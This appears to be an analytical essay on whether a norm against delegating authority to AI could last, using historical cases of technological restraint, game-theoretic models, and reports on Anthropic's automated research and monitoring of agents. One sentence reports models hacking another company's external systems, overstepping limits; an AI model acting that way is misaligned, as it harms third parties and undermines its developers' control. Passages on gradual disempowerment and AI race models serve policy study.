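AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects more recent examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. These are cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three: stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere; nuclear power; and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

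AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives enormous figures for the value lost by not pursuing certain technologies, but the people who could have pursued them would have received only a small part of that value.

| Technology | Value forgone | What those deciding could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Around $10 billion a year for a large country |
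| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in some countries | Cheaper power and cleaner air for voters, but little for regulators |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Perhaps billions in profit for a vaccine company, but little for its ethics reviewers |

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is that the real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

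**Geoengineering.** AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth would cost only $1–10 billion a year. Before 2006, climate scientists had a taboo against even publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared a year. Researchers still had difficulty running outdoor experiments. In 2011 the funders of a British project postponed a plan to spray a little water from a balloon, and it never went ahead. The report found that no outdoor experiment with particles in the stratosphere was under way in 2023, because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering and environmental groups campaigned against individual tests. This restraint has since weakened, and in 2025 ARIA, a British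 government research agency, agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

Realism explains well why countries have not deployed solar geoengineering. Most of the benefits would come decades from now, and each country would prefer that another one paid and took the blame for any droughts that followed. No rival was gaining by going ahead. The gain may not look large yet, since Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies. Realism explains the lack of experiments less well. They are cheap, and a purely self-interested government would want to know whether the technology worked. If it does work, much of the harm from waiting will fall on people in hot or low-lying countries who had little say.

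The companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares countries that made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy closed all of its own after a referendum in 1987. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger attributes both increases largely to stricter safety rules.

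A realist would say that the United States stopped building reactors because they were a bad investment. The Carnegie Endowment notes that delays and cost overruns have repeatedly crushed hopes for American nuclear power. The Cato Institute notes that the costs promised for a later generation of designs were far below what builders were achieving. But public opposition was one reason for the stricter rules, so the restraint may have caused some of the expense.

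Germany is a better test because its reactors already existed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, mainly less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion. Germany also became more dependent on imported fuel, which a government concerned with power should have wanted to avoid.

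Germany did give up a real gain, and the public debate made the cost fairly well known. But the case fits AI Impacts' selection rule poorly, because German voters mostly feared an accident in Germany, not harm to others. They may have misjudged their interests, but they were still acting on them. Such restraint can also fade when costs rise. Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power in 2025, after several years of high energy prices, and Italy's government has been preparing to allow reactors again.

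**Challenge trials.** In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, so they learn faster whether a vaccine works. More than 38,000 people offered to join such trials for Covid-19, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that earlier challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, which might have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method in the same study gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives.

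The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. Elsewhere in the study, Heninger says that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months but could take as few as eight. Even eight months of preparation would have run past July, so a standard challenge trial might have saved little or no time. To save months, researchers would have had to skip steps that protected the volunteers.

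The vaccine companies had a reason to hurry and probably knew it. They held back because they needed approval from regulators and from institutional review boards, the committees that judge whether medical research is ethical. A board gets much more blame for a death than credit for a discovery. The general record of challenge trials is reassuring. IFP cites a review that found no deaths among more than 15,000 participants, but it also says that American rules make the trials harder to set up and less valuable commercially.

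A realist can easily explain why the companies obeyed, because a company that infected people without permission could have lost its business. The boards' conduct needs a different explanation. Congress created them in 1974, after scandals over experiments on prisoners, patients and disabled children, and gave them the power to refuse but no share of the gain. The people harmed by any delay were those who died waiting for a vaccine, and they had no say in the decision.

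### Edited babies

AI Impacts also lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case, but has not investigated it. Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the changes on to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, a gene HIV normally needs to enter cells. A third child was born later.

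Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The punishment may have discouraged imitators, but it came too late to stop him. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and not reported them.

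He Jiankui seems to have hoped for fame, and he must have known that most of his field opposed what he was doing. The medical gain was very small. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. Most couples at risk of having a child with a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Only a few couples need editing, and the ban mainly harms them. No country has gained an advantage over the others by allowing such editing.

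The realist explanation therefore works for now, because breaking the norm has not yet brought large gains. Bans were still widespread at the start of 2026. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none expressly permitted them. In May 2025, three organizations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would research embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. The norm will face a harder test if editing becomes safe and one country lets clinics sell it to parents who want healthier or cleverer children.

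### Cases chosen because restraint occurred

Kaufmann and Pape picked Britain because it was the most extreme example they could find, and AI Impacts looks specifically for technologies that people resisted. Cases chosen this way can show that restraint is possible even when it requires sacrifice, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens.

Studying only cases where restraint held can also mislead us about why it held. Suppose forty profitable technologies met fierce public opposition, and companies went ahead with 32 of them anyway. A researcher who studies only the other eight will find fierce opposition every time and may conclude that opposition works, although it failed in four cases out of five. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that a theory built on one case needs testing on others, and they suggest including cases where governments considered a costly moral action and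 decided against it, such as the Allies' decision not to bomb Auschwitz.

A different bias makes restraint look rarer than it is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out that people remember the dangerous technologies that were built and forget the ones that weren't. They also tend to assume an abandoned technology would never have worked. His long list of examples includes nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. But cost, infighting or accident explains many of these cases better than any norm does. English investors, for example, avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

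### When costly restraint lasted

Britain's campaign and Germany's closure of working reactors hold up best against the realist rereading. The challenge trials partly hold up, because the review boards had real power to refuse. With so few cases, what they have in common can only suggest what makes restraint last.

In all three cases, the people who stood to gain most did not control the decision. The planters and slave merchants could count on only 20 to 36 committed members of the House of Commons around 1800. German electricity companies could not overrule the government, and vaccine companies could not overrule the boards. If one group had both made the decision and kept most of the profit, restraint would probably have been much weaker.

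Breaches were also fairly easy to see. A slave ship carried the evidence on board, though changing its flag often protected it. A reactor takes years to build, and a challenge trial needs staff and volunteers who can disclose it. As AI Impacts notes, it may be harder to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous AI or updating a search engine.

Those who held back could also bear the loss. Two per cent of national income was a large sacrifice, but it did not threaten Britain's survival, especially after the navy had destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805. Germany could burn more coal and gas, and vaccine companies could run ordinary trials. In each case restraint meant a more expensive or slower way of getting much the same thing. Maas writes that in some of his cases it also helped that the technology offered no profitable uses during its development. He thinks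 this condition is absent or weaker for AI.

Of these cases, only the slave trade came close to direct competition for power. France and the United States, both serious maritime rivals of Britain, gained business that Britain gave up. But by the late 1830s the main remaining importers were Brazil and Cuba, neither of which could have used its sugar profits to defeat Britain. Germany's decision to close its reactors gave no country a military advantage over it, and the disputes over challenge trials and embryo editing were mostly between regulators, scientists and companies.

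None of these cases therefore shows a government holding back while a dangerous rival used the same forbidden means to overtake it. Realists are most confident that a norm will fail in that situation, and a norm against delegating authority to AI might have to hold there if the gains from delegating are large enough. Britain came closest to that situation in its disputes with the United States, and each time it gave up the searches rather than risk a war.

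## What would a norm against delegating authority to AI forbid, and what would a breach pay?

A norm against delegating authority to AI lacks a target as obvious as the slave ship was for abolitionists, because people already use AI in many ways that hardly anyone wants to ban. The norm's definition also affects how tempting a breach would be, since a narrow norm would let actors get most of the gains from AI without breaking it.

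### Where delegation begins

A bank could use AI in its lending department in four ways:

- As a tool: the system adds up an applicant's debts, and a loan officer decides.
- As an adviser: the system recommends a decision, and the officer weighs the recommendation before she decides.
- Under review: the system approves and refuses loans, and officers check its decisions and can overturn them.
- With no practical way back: the system decides, the bank has let its loan officers go, and it would lose most of its customers before it could train new ones.

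Authority passes to the system once people no longer make the decision or can no longer reverse it, so the norm would allow the bank to use AI as a tool or an adviser but would forbid the arrangement that can't be undone. Cases where an officer reviews the system's decisions are harder to classify. The officer keeps final authority if they can find and overturn a bad refusal, but not if they see only monthly totals.

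*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), also treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, not just the division of a job into parts. It notes that delegated tasks differ in how much freedom the system has, how closely someone monitors it, and whether anyone can undo the results. Executing a trade or deleting a database calls for stricter limits than drafting an email.

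A norm would also have to consider whether people can end the arrangement. The bank can still reverse any single loan refusal long after it has lost the ability to lend without the machine. An army with an automated launch system has the opposite problem, because it can switch the system off tomorrow but cannot call back a missile already fired.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from the research group Epoch AI for how much of a task AI does. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The scale is useful, but the amount of work AI does doesn't determine how much authority it has. A programmer may let AI write a whole program and still decide whether to use it,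 while a judge who writes every word of her rulings has given up the decision if she always imposes the sentence a computer recommends.

### Signing without deciding

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The British monarch must assent to every act of Parliament but has not refused since 1708, and so has formal authority over legislation but almost no real authority. Aghion and Tirole argued that real authority in companies goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative.

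Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies this distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

Suppose a loan officer has to approve 200 of the system's recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. If checking an application properly takes half an hour, she can judge only 16 of them herself, and her signature on the other 184 adds nothing. The bank could still truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every loan.

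Her record of overruling the system would not show who really decides, because she may agree with it for good reasons. The bank could test this by slipping in some applications with deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many she catches.

Park adds that some of the real authority goes to the company that supplies the system. He calls this "stacked delegation", since the bank hands its judgement to a model whose limits the supplier has already set. He gave models 20 business dilemmas with two options each, and tried to change their recommendations by changing the circumstances. After alignment training, in which developers fit a model to values such as honesty and avoiding harm, Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Park tested models, not managers, so his results don't show how often managers follow the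 advice. But they suggest that a norm aimed only at machines would not cover the people who configure them.

People also hand over personal decisions without pressure from an employer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some users asked it for romantic messages, seemed to send them word for word, and later regretted it because "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations that could badly distort a user's beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand. But users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this sort more highly than average, so some may like being told what to do.

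### Why rivals push each other to delegate

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is the best-known account of where this could lead. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, votes and consumer choices will count for less, and institutions will have less reason to keep people content. This could happen through many small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power.

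Competition makes it hard for a single company to avoid delegating decisions to AI. Suppose two firms sell a service for £100 that costs each of them £90 to provide, including £15 for the staff who make decisions. One firm replaces those staff with a system that costs £3, which reduces its costs to £78 and raises its profit from £10 to £22 per sale. It can then cut its price to £88 and still make £10, while its rival has to match the price and loses £2 on every sale. The second firm will probably delegate too, even if its owners think that people ought to decide. Once both have done so, neither makes more than it did at the start. Their customers pay less, and the staff have lost their jobs.

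Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face similar pressure, because a government that insists on slower human decisions may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. A state that taxed AI-run companies instead of wages would also depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do now. Elected officials might still sign laws and hold formal authority over a process they no longer controlled.

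Employees would lose first, and later so would everyone whose influence depended on being needed. The managers who choose to delegate would keep the savings and bear only a tiny share of that wider loss. This suggests that restraint may not last, because it lasted in cases such as Britain's campaign against the slave trade, where the people with the most to gain from a breach were not in charge.

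The forecast could still be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stops improving before it can replace people in most important roles, institutions will still need people. Competition does not always favour machines either. Tomašev and colleagues note that where mistakes would be very serious, a human may cost less than an AI system and the monitoring it would need.

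### Proposals for AI taboos

One way to resist this pressure would be to make some uses of AI shameful. In Schneider's *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider offers five candidates, though he isn't sure he would stand behind them in the end:

- Do not pass on raw AI output. Explain the idea in your own words first.
- Do not ask people to spend more attention on something than you spent making it.
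- Do not give bots names that sound like people's.
- Do not promote a project until at least two humans are working on it.
- Do not require workers or students to automate what they do.

Schneider wants these rules to be stricter than the danger seems to justify. Most heavy users of AI believe they are too careful to fall into its traps, and he thinks a culture has to protect them from that overconfidence. He compares the rules to religious bans on idols, some of which forbid statues even if no one worships them. Schelling's account of the nuclear line suggests another advantage of strict rules. People can tell much more easily whether a colleague has pasted in a chatbot's answer than whether he thought about it.

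Only some of the five rules would protect authority. The rule against raw output comes closest to protecting an individual's authority, since a manager who has to explain a recommendation in her own words must at least understand it. But she could still explain a decision she had no real power to change. The rule against compulsory automation addresses competition between companies more directly, but it would also forbid many uses of AI only as a tool.

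Schneider accepts that a taboo won't work unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Embarrassment may stop a person from sending an AI-written love letter, but it is less likely to stop a company whose share price rises when it replaces staff with AI. He wants public policy to impose the penalty on companies.

A boycott is a stronger sanction. The novelist Paul Kingsnorth's campaign Writers Against AI asks writers to pledge not to use AI in their work or support writers who do. The blogger ayjay writes in *against AI?* that he thinks he meets the first condition but isn't sure. He uses Claude several times a week for recipes and baseball news, and whether that breaks the pledge depends on what counts as his work as a writer.

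An earlier attempt to set a limit on AI development failed. Willison (2023) quotes a passage in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line" in ethical AI development. They wanted researchers to understand the effects of software that convincingly mimics people before building it. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A few researchers had proposed this norm and few others had adopted it, so its failure is weak evidence of how an established taboo would fare. But it does show that a profitable product can spread quickly when nobody enforces the norm against it.

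### What delegation pays now

The gain from breaking the norm is how much more a company gets from delegating to AI than from the best use of AI that the norm allows. If a company is twice as productive when AI advises its staff as it would be without AI, and 2.2 times as productive when AI decides alone, breaking the norm adds only 10 per cent. Figures for the total benefit of AI can therefore greatly overstate the gain from a breach.

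Anthropic uses Claude to help build Claude's successors. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by the company's index of research automation, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did more than 90 per cent of the work at the level of collaborator or above, but none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself, using Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The index also doesn't measure profit or show who had authority, and a person still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads".

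METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made a more modest outside estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

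Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the broader complaint that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

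Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. Most of the company's extra speed seems to have come from uses that a norm against delegation would allow, so even Anthropic may so far have little to gain from breaking the norm.

The gains are also uneven. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased the amount of code developers wrote much more than the amount of software they released. McKinsey's 2026 survey found no growth in the share of companies reporting an effect on profits. Neither result separates delegation from other uses of AI, but both suggest that faster work on one task often doesn't produce something a company can sell.

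### What it might pay later

Governments and companies may act on the gains they expect, which are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, sets out three futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic sells the technology, so it has an interest in others believing such forecasts, but its rivals cannot safely ignore them.

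There is also reason to expect the gain from a breach to grow faster than the technology improves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

Suppose human review takes a fifth of the time a project needed before AI, and AI does everything else s times as fast. The whole project then runs 1/(0.2 + 0.8/s) times as fast as before. If AI also takes over the review, the project runs s times as fast.

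| Speed of AI compared with people | Whole project, with human review | Whole project, with AI review | Advantage from giving up human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2 times | 1.2 times as fast |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 10 times | 2.8 times as fast |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 100 times | 21 times as fast |

A company that keeps human review can never go more than five times as fast as it did before, however good the AI becomes. Real companies have intermediate options, such as using AI to help the reviewers or checking only the riskiest work. Anthropic has already automated much of its monitoring. Raj reports that software checks every action by its roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Employees also supervise agents in the course of their work,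 but people can still examine only a small part of the activity.

### Nuclear use and AI delegation compared

The two norms differ in most of the respects that matter to a realist.

| | Using a nuclear weapon | Delegating authority to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | Usually small or doubtful, but possibly decisive in a war the state is losing | Small or uneven now, possibly very large later |
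| Who gains | The attacking state, if the strike works | The company or government that delegates, and often its customers |
| Harm to the breaker | Possible nuclear retaliation and the loss of allies | Costly errors and accidents, and later a share in everyone's loss of control |
| Sharpness of the line | Sharp, since an explosion is easy to recognize | Blurred, since people may keep signing after they have stopped deciding |
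| Number of actors | Nine nuclear-armed states | A few leading AI developers, but millions of organizations that use their systems |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the deaths, though the state can stop after one strike | Often easy for a single decision, harder once an organization depends on the system |

A realist would predict from this table that the norm will hold where delegation brings little advantage and fail where rivals compete hardest. Rulers will probably keep personal control of decisions that protect their own power, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, people will probably keep formal authority longer than real authority, because signing off on a decision takes little effort and reassures customers and regulators. The prediction would be wrong if many organizations kept real human control for years while their competitors gained an advantage by giving it up.

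The number of actors may matter less than the table suggests. If Park is right that customers cannot loosen the limits a developer has trained into a model, a few developers could restrict what millions of organizations can delegate. They would have to give up sales to do so, and each would worry about losing customers to another developer.

Anthropic's recent conduct fits the realist view fairly well. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to improve AI more slowly, while his own company was moving twice as fast as a year earlier. This need not be hypocrisy, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated. But realists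 expect a company that would lose by stopping alone to restrain itself only if its rivals do too.

### Restraint because the systems fail

Today's AI systems also give their owners a selfish reason for restraint, because they make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody wanted. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Self-interest is enough to explain such a pause, without any norm.

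Suppose the bank saves £20 on each application by letting the system decide, and each bad loan costs it £10,000. Delegation saves money only if the system makes fewer than one extra bad loan per 500 applications compared with a loan officer. If it makes one extra bad loan per 100, the bank loses £100 per application to save £20, so it will keep its loan officers. If later versions make one per 1,000, the loss falls to £10 and the bank no longer has a financial reason to hold back.

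An observer could easily mistake the bank's earlier caution for a norm. The bank's calculation also includes only the errors it pays for. If the system wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, she may lose the house she wanted to buy, while the bank loses one customer and may never find out that the refusal was a mistake.

Better systems would remove this reason for restraint but not the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that works well enough for everyone to rely on it, because institutions are unlikely to stop needing people while the machines keep failing. The selfish case for keeping people in charge would therefore weaken as the case for the norm grew stronger. A realist would expect organizations to give up human control one task at a time, starting where the systems seldom fail or where someone else suffers the consequences when they do.

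## What could deter a breach when retaliation in kind means more delegation?

Even if better AI systems removed the selfish reasons for keeping people in charge, an organization might still avoid delegating because it feared how others would respond. Such fear helps restrain nuclear states. But the obvious response to a rival's delegation is to delegate too, which does the rival very little harm.

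A state that launches a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed enemy may lose its cities, whereas a bank that lets an AI make its lending decisions may see its competitors do the same a year later. The bank then loses its lead, and its profits may fall back to where they started, but it is hardly worse off for having gone first.

A threat to delegate in return is easy to believe, unlike a threat of massive retaliation, because a bank whose competitor has just cut its costs by delegating has a strong reason to do the same. But the threat fails to deter the competitor because the punishment is so mild.

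### How much patience restraint needs

A repeated game shows how much this matters. It is the game the two navies played over their fishing boats, with letters in place of numbers. In each period, an actor gets R if both sides keep the norm, P if both break it, and T if it breaks the norm alone. A single breach ends restraint for good, so the breaker gets T once and P ever after. If δ is again the weight an actor gives to the next period relative to this one, restraint pays when

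δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from breaking the norm, and the bottom is how far the breaker's payoff falls once the other side responds.

| Situation | T | R | P | Smallest weight that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-like: joint breach is a disaster | 5 | 3 | −1000 | 0.002 |
| Joint breach is fairly costly | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a larger gain | 21 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
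| AI-like: joint breach costs almost nothing | 5 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| The same, with a larger gain | 21 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.994 |

In the nuclear-like case, even a ruler who cared about the next period only one five-hundredth as much as about this one would hold back. Unlikely retaliation can also deter an attack. If the victim retaliated only one time in a hundred, and the attacker otherwise went on getting 5, the attacker's expected later payoff would be about −5, and a weight of only 0.2 on the next period would be enough to deter the attack.

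In the AI-like case, the actor that breaks the norm gains 2 at once and then loses 0.1 in each later period, so retaliation takes 20 periods to cancel the gain from one period in the lead.

A period here is the time rivals take to notice a breach and catch up. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would hold back in the AI-like case only if its rivals could respond within about six months. If T were 21, they would have to respond within about three weeks.

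Patience can't deter a breach if the company that delegates first keeps enough of its lead, perhaps because it has collected more data or won its rivals' customers. If it gets 5 in the first period and 3.5 in every later one, compared with a steady 3 (R) for holding back, it does better by delegating, however much it values future payoffs. The same is true whenever its later payoff is R or more.

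The other change is that both sides may do at least as well after a joint breach as they did before. The two firms in the earlier pricing example each made £10 a sale both before and after they delegated, so P equalled R. If delegation also brought in new customers, P would exceed R and the firms would not want a norm. Their former staff and citizens whose influence depended on being needed might still lose, but they are not players in the game. A norm that protected them would have to come from outside the industry.

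The model assumes that there are two identical actors, that payoffs stay constant, that nobody makes mistakes, and that each side always detects a breach after one period. Most of these assumptions make restraint look easier to sustain than it would be in practice. Thousands of companies may be competing, and an organization can hide delegation for years by having people sign decisions they no longer make. Because retaliation is permanent, one false alarm would end the norm. Even if the actors are patient enough, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because if each expects the other to delegate, both will.

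The model also deliberately leaves out any belief that delegation is wrong, to show how much restraint a realist should expect from retaliation in kind alone, which for AI is very little.

### When delegation harms the delegator

Restraint would be easier if delegation damaged the organizations that did it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who can either check an AI system's output or accept it with little scrutiny. Everyone benefits if most people check, but checking takes effort and one person's care makes little difference, so each does better by accepting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a person does best by accepting while the other checks, less well if both check, worse if both accept, and worst by checking alone.

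Hila expects careful people to drift into delegation because holding out puts them at a disadvantage. Delegation saves everyone effort at first, but past some level of use, errors spread and people lose the skill to notice them. By then the delegators are harmed too, but none of them gains by stopping alone. Hila thinks small groups such as start-ups are different. Members who want the same good product may face a coordination game over whether to disclose their use of AI. Each does best by doing what the others do, and talking may be enough to settle on the better rule.

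Hila's model is not based on data, so it cannot show how soon the harm would arrive. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that it is still an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative.

The size of the harm determines which game the actors are playing. Suppose delegation lowers the delegator's payoff by K in every period, and an actor who is alone in keeping the norm gets 0. The other payoffs are those of the AI-like case, with T = 5.

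| Harm to the delegator (K) | Payoff from breaking alone | Payoff if both break | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.9 | Prisoner's dilemma: restraint needs a weight of 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 | Prisoner's dilemma: restraint needs a weight of 0.48 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | Coordination game: each holds back if it expects the other to |
| 3 | 2 | −0.1 | Each holds back whatever the other does |

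A harm of 1 halves the patience required, and a harm of 3 makes the norm unnecessary. But the harm deters actors only if they feel it soon and believe that delegation causes it. With a weight of 0.9 per period, a loss that arrives ten periods later has to be nearly 6 to cancel a gain of 2 today. A manager who expects to leave in three years may not count that loss.

### Would a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

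The largest proposed harm is losing control of AI altogether. Two recent models of this danger have nearly opposite results. Both concern states racing to build very powerful AI, a narrower subject than delegation, but they show when fear of a common disaster can restrain rivals.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race, especially when they are about equally advanced. If they think the harm would be large enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, the result may be a game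 of trust, in which each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. Or the leader may pause while the state that is behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards a pause, and cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people think the danger is growing. Letters and polls are weak evidence of what governments believe.

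Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once the race is under way. His model is about deploying artificial general intelligence, which could do all the intellectual work people do. Whoever deploys it first wins a prize V with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs both sides D. Deploying costs I. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are

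first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. The state prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that deploying costs 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of going safely. Each side will want to be first once the prize is worth 12.5. But deploying is worth the risk only once the prize reaches a higher threshold, which is 37.5 if a disaster would cost 100 and 262.5 if it would cost 1,000. Between 12.5 and that threshold, each side deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

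He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits stays alive. There the damage from war counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Waiting doesn't protect a state in the AI race, because its rival's mistake would destroy it too.

Fear can even speed up the race, because if each side thinks it would be more careful than the other, each has an extra reason to go first. If a disaster would mean a loss of 50, and a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, it would deploy for a prize of 6.25 instead of 12.5.

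The two models differ mainly in what happens if a state waits. In Tan's model, a state either goes first or lets its rival go first, so waiting never prevents the disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's pause can reduce the risk, and both states can pause together. Their assumption seems more reasonable before a race begins or while rivals can still check on each other, but Tan's fits better once each side believes the other is about to deploy.

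Neither model helps much with everyday delegation. A bank that automates its lending adds almost nothing to the risk of a global disaster, and it would suffer from one whether or not it had automated. The danger is therefore very unlikely to affect its decision, and Tan's cancellation works the same way.

### Fines and liability

A punishment can work only if it falls on the breaker and not on everyone. The simplest such punishment is a fine. If a regulator detects a breach with probability q and then imposes a fine F, an actor considering a single breach expects to pay qF, and is deterred when qF is at least the gain from the breach, T − R.

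With T at 5 and R at 3, the fine must be at least 4 if the regulator catches half of all breaches, and 20 if it catches one in ten. If T rises to 21, a one-in-ten chance of detection requires a fine of 180. That is 60 periods of the company's ordinary earnings, more than most companies could pay.

Whether a fine is repeated matters as much as its size. In the AI-like case, an expected fine of 1 for the first breach alone lowers the weight needed for restraint only from 0.95 to 0.91. If the regulator imposes the same expected fine in every period that a company delegates, it falls to 0.48, because the fine then has the same effect as a harm of 1 to the delegator.

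The weak point is q, because a regulator can easily see that a bank uses AI, but not whether its loan officers still decide anything. The regulator could plant bad recommendations to see whether the officers catch them, as the bank itself might, but it would also have to want to find a breach. A government that hopes its own companies will beat foreign ones has a reason not to look hard.

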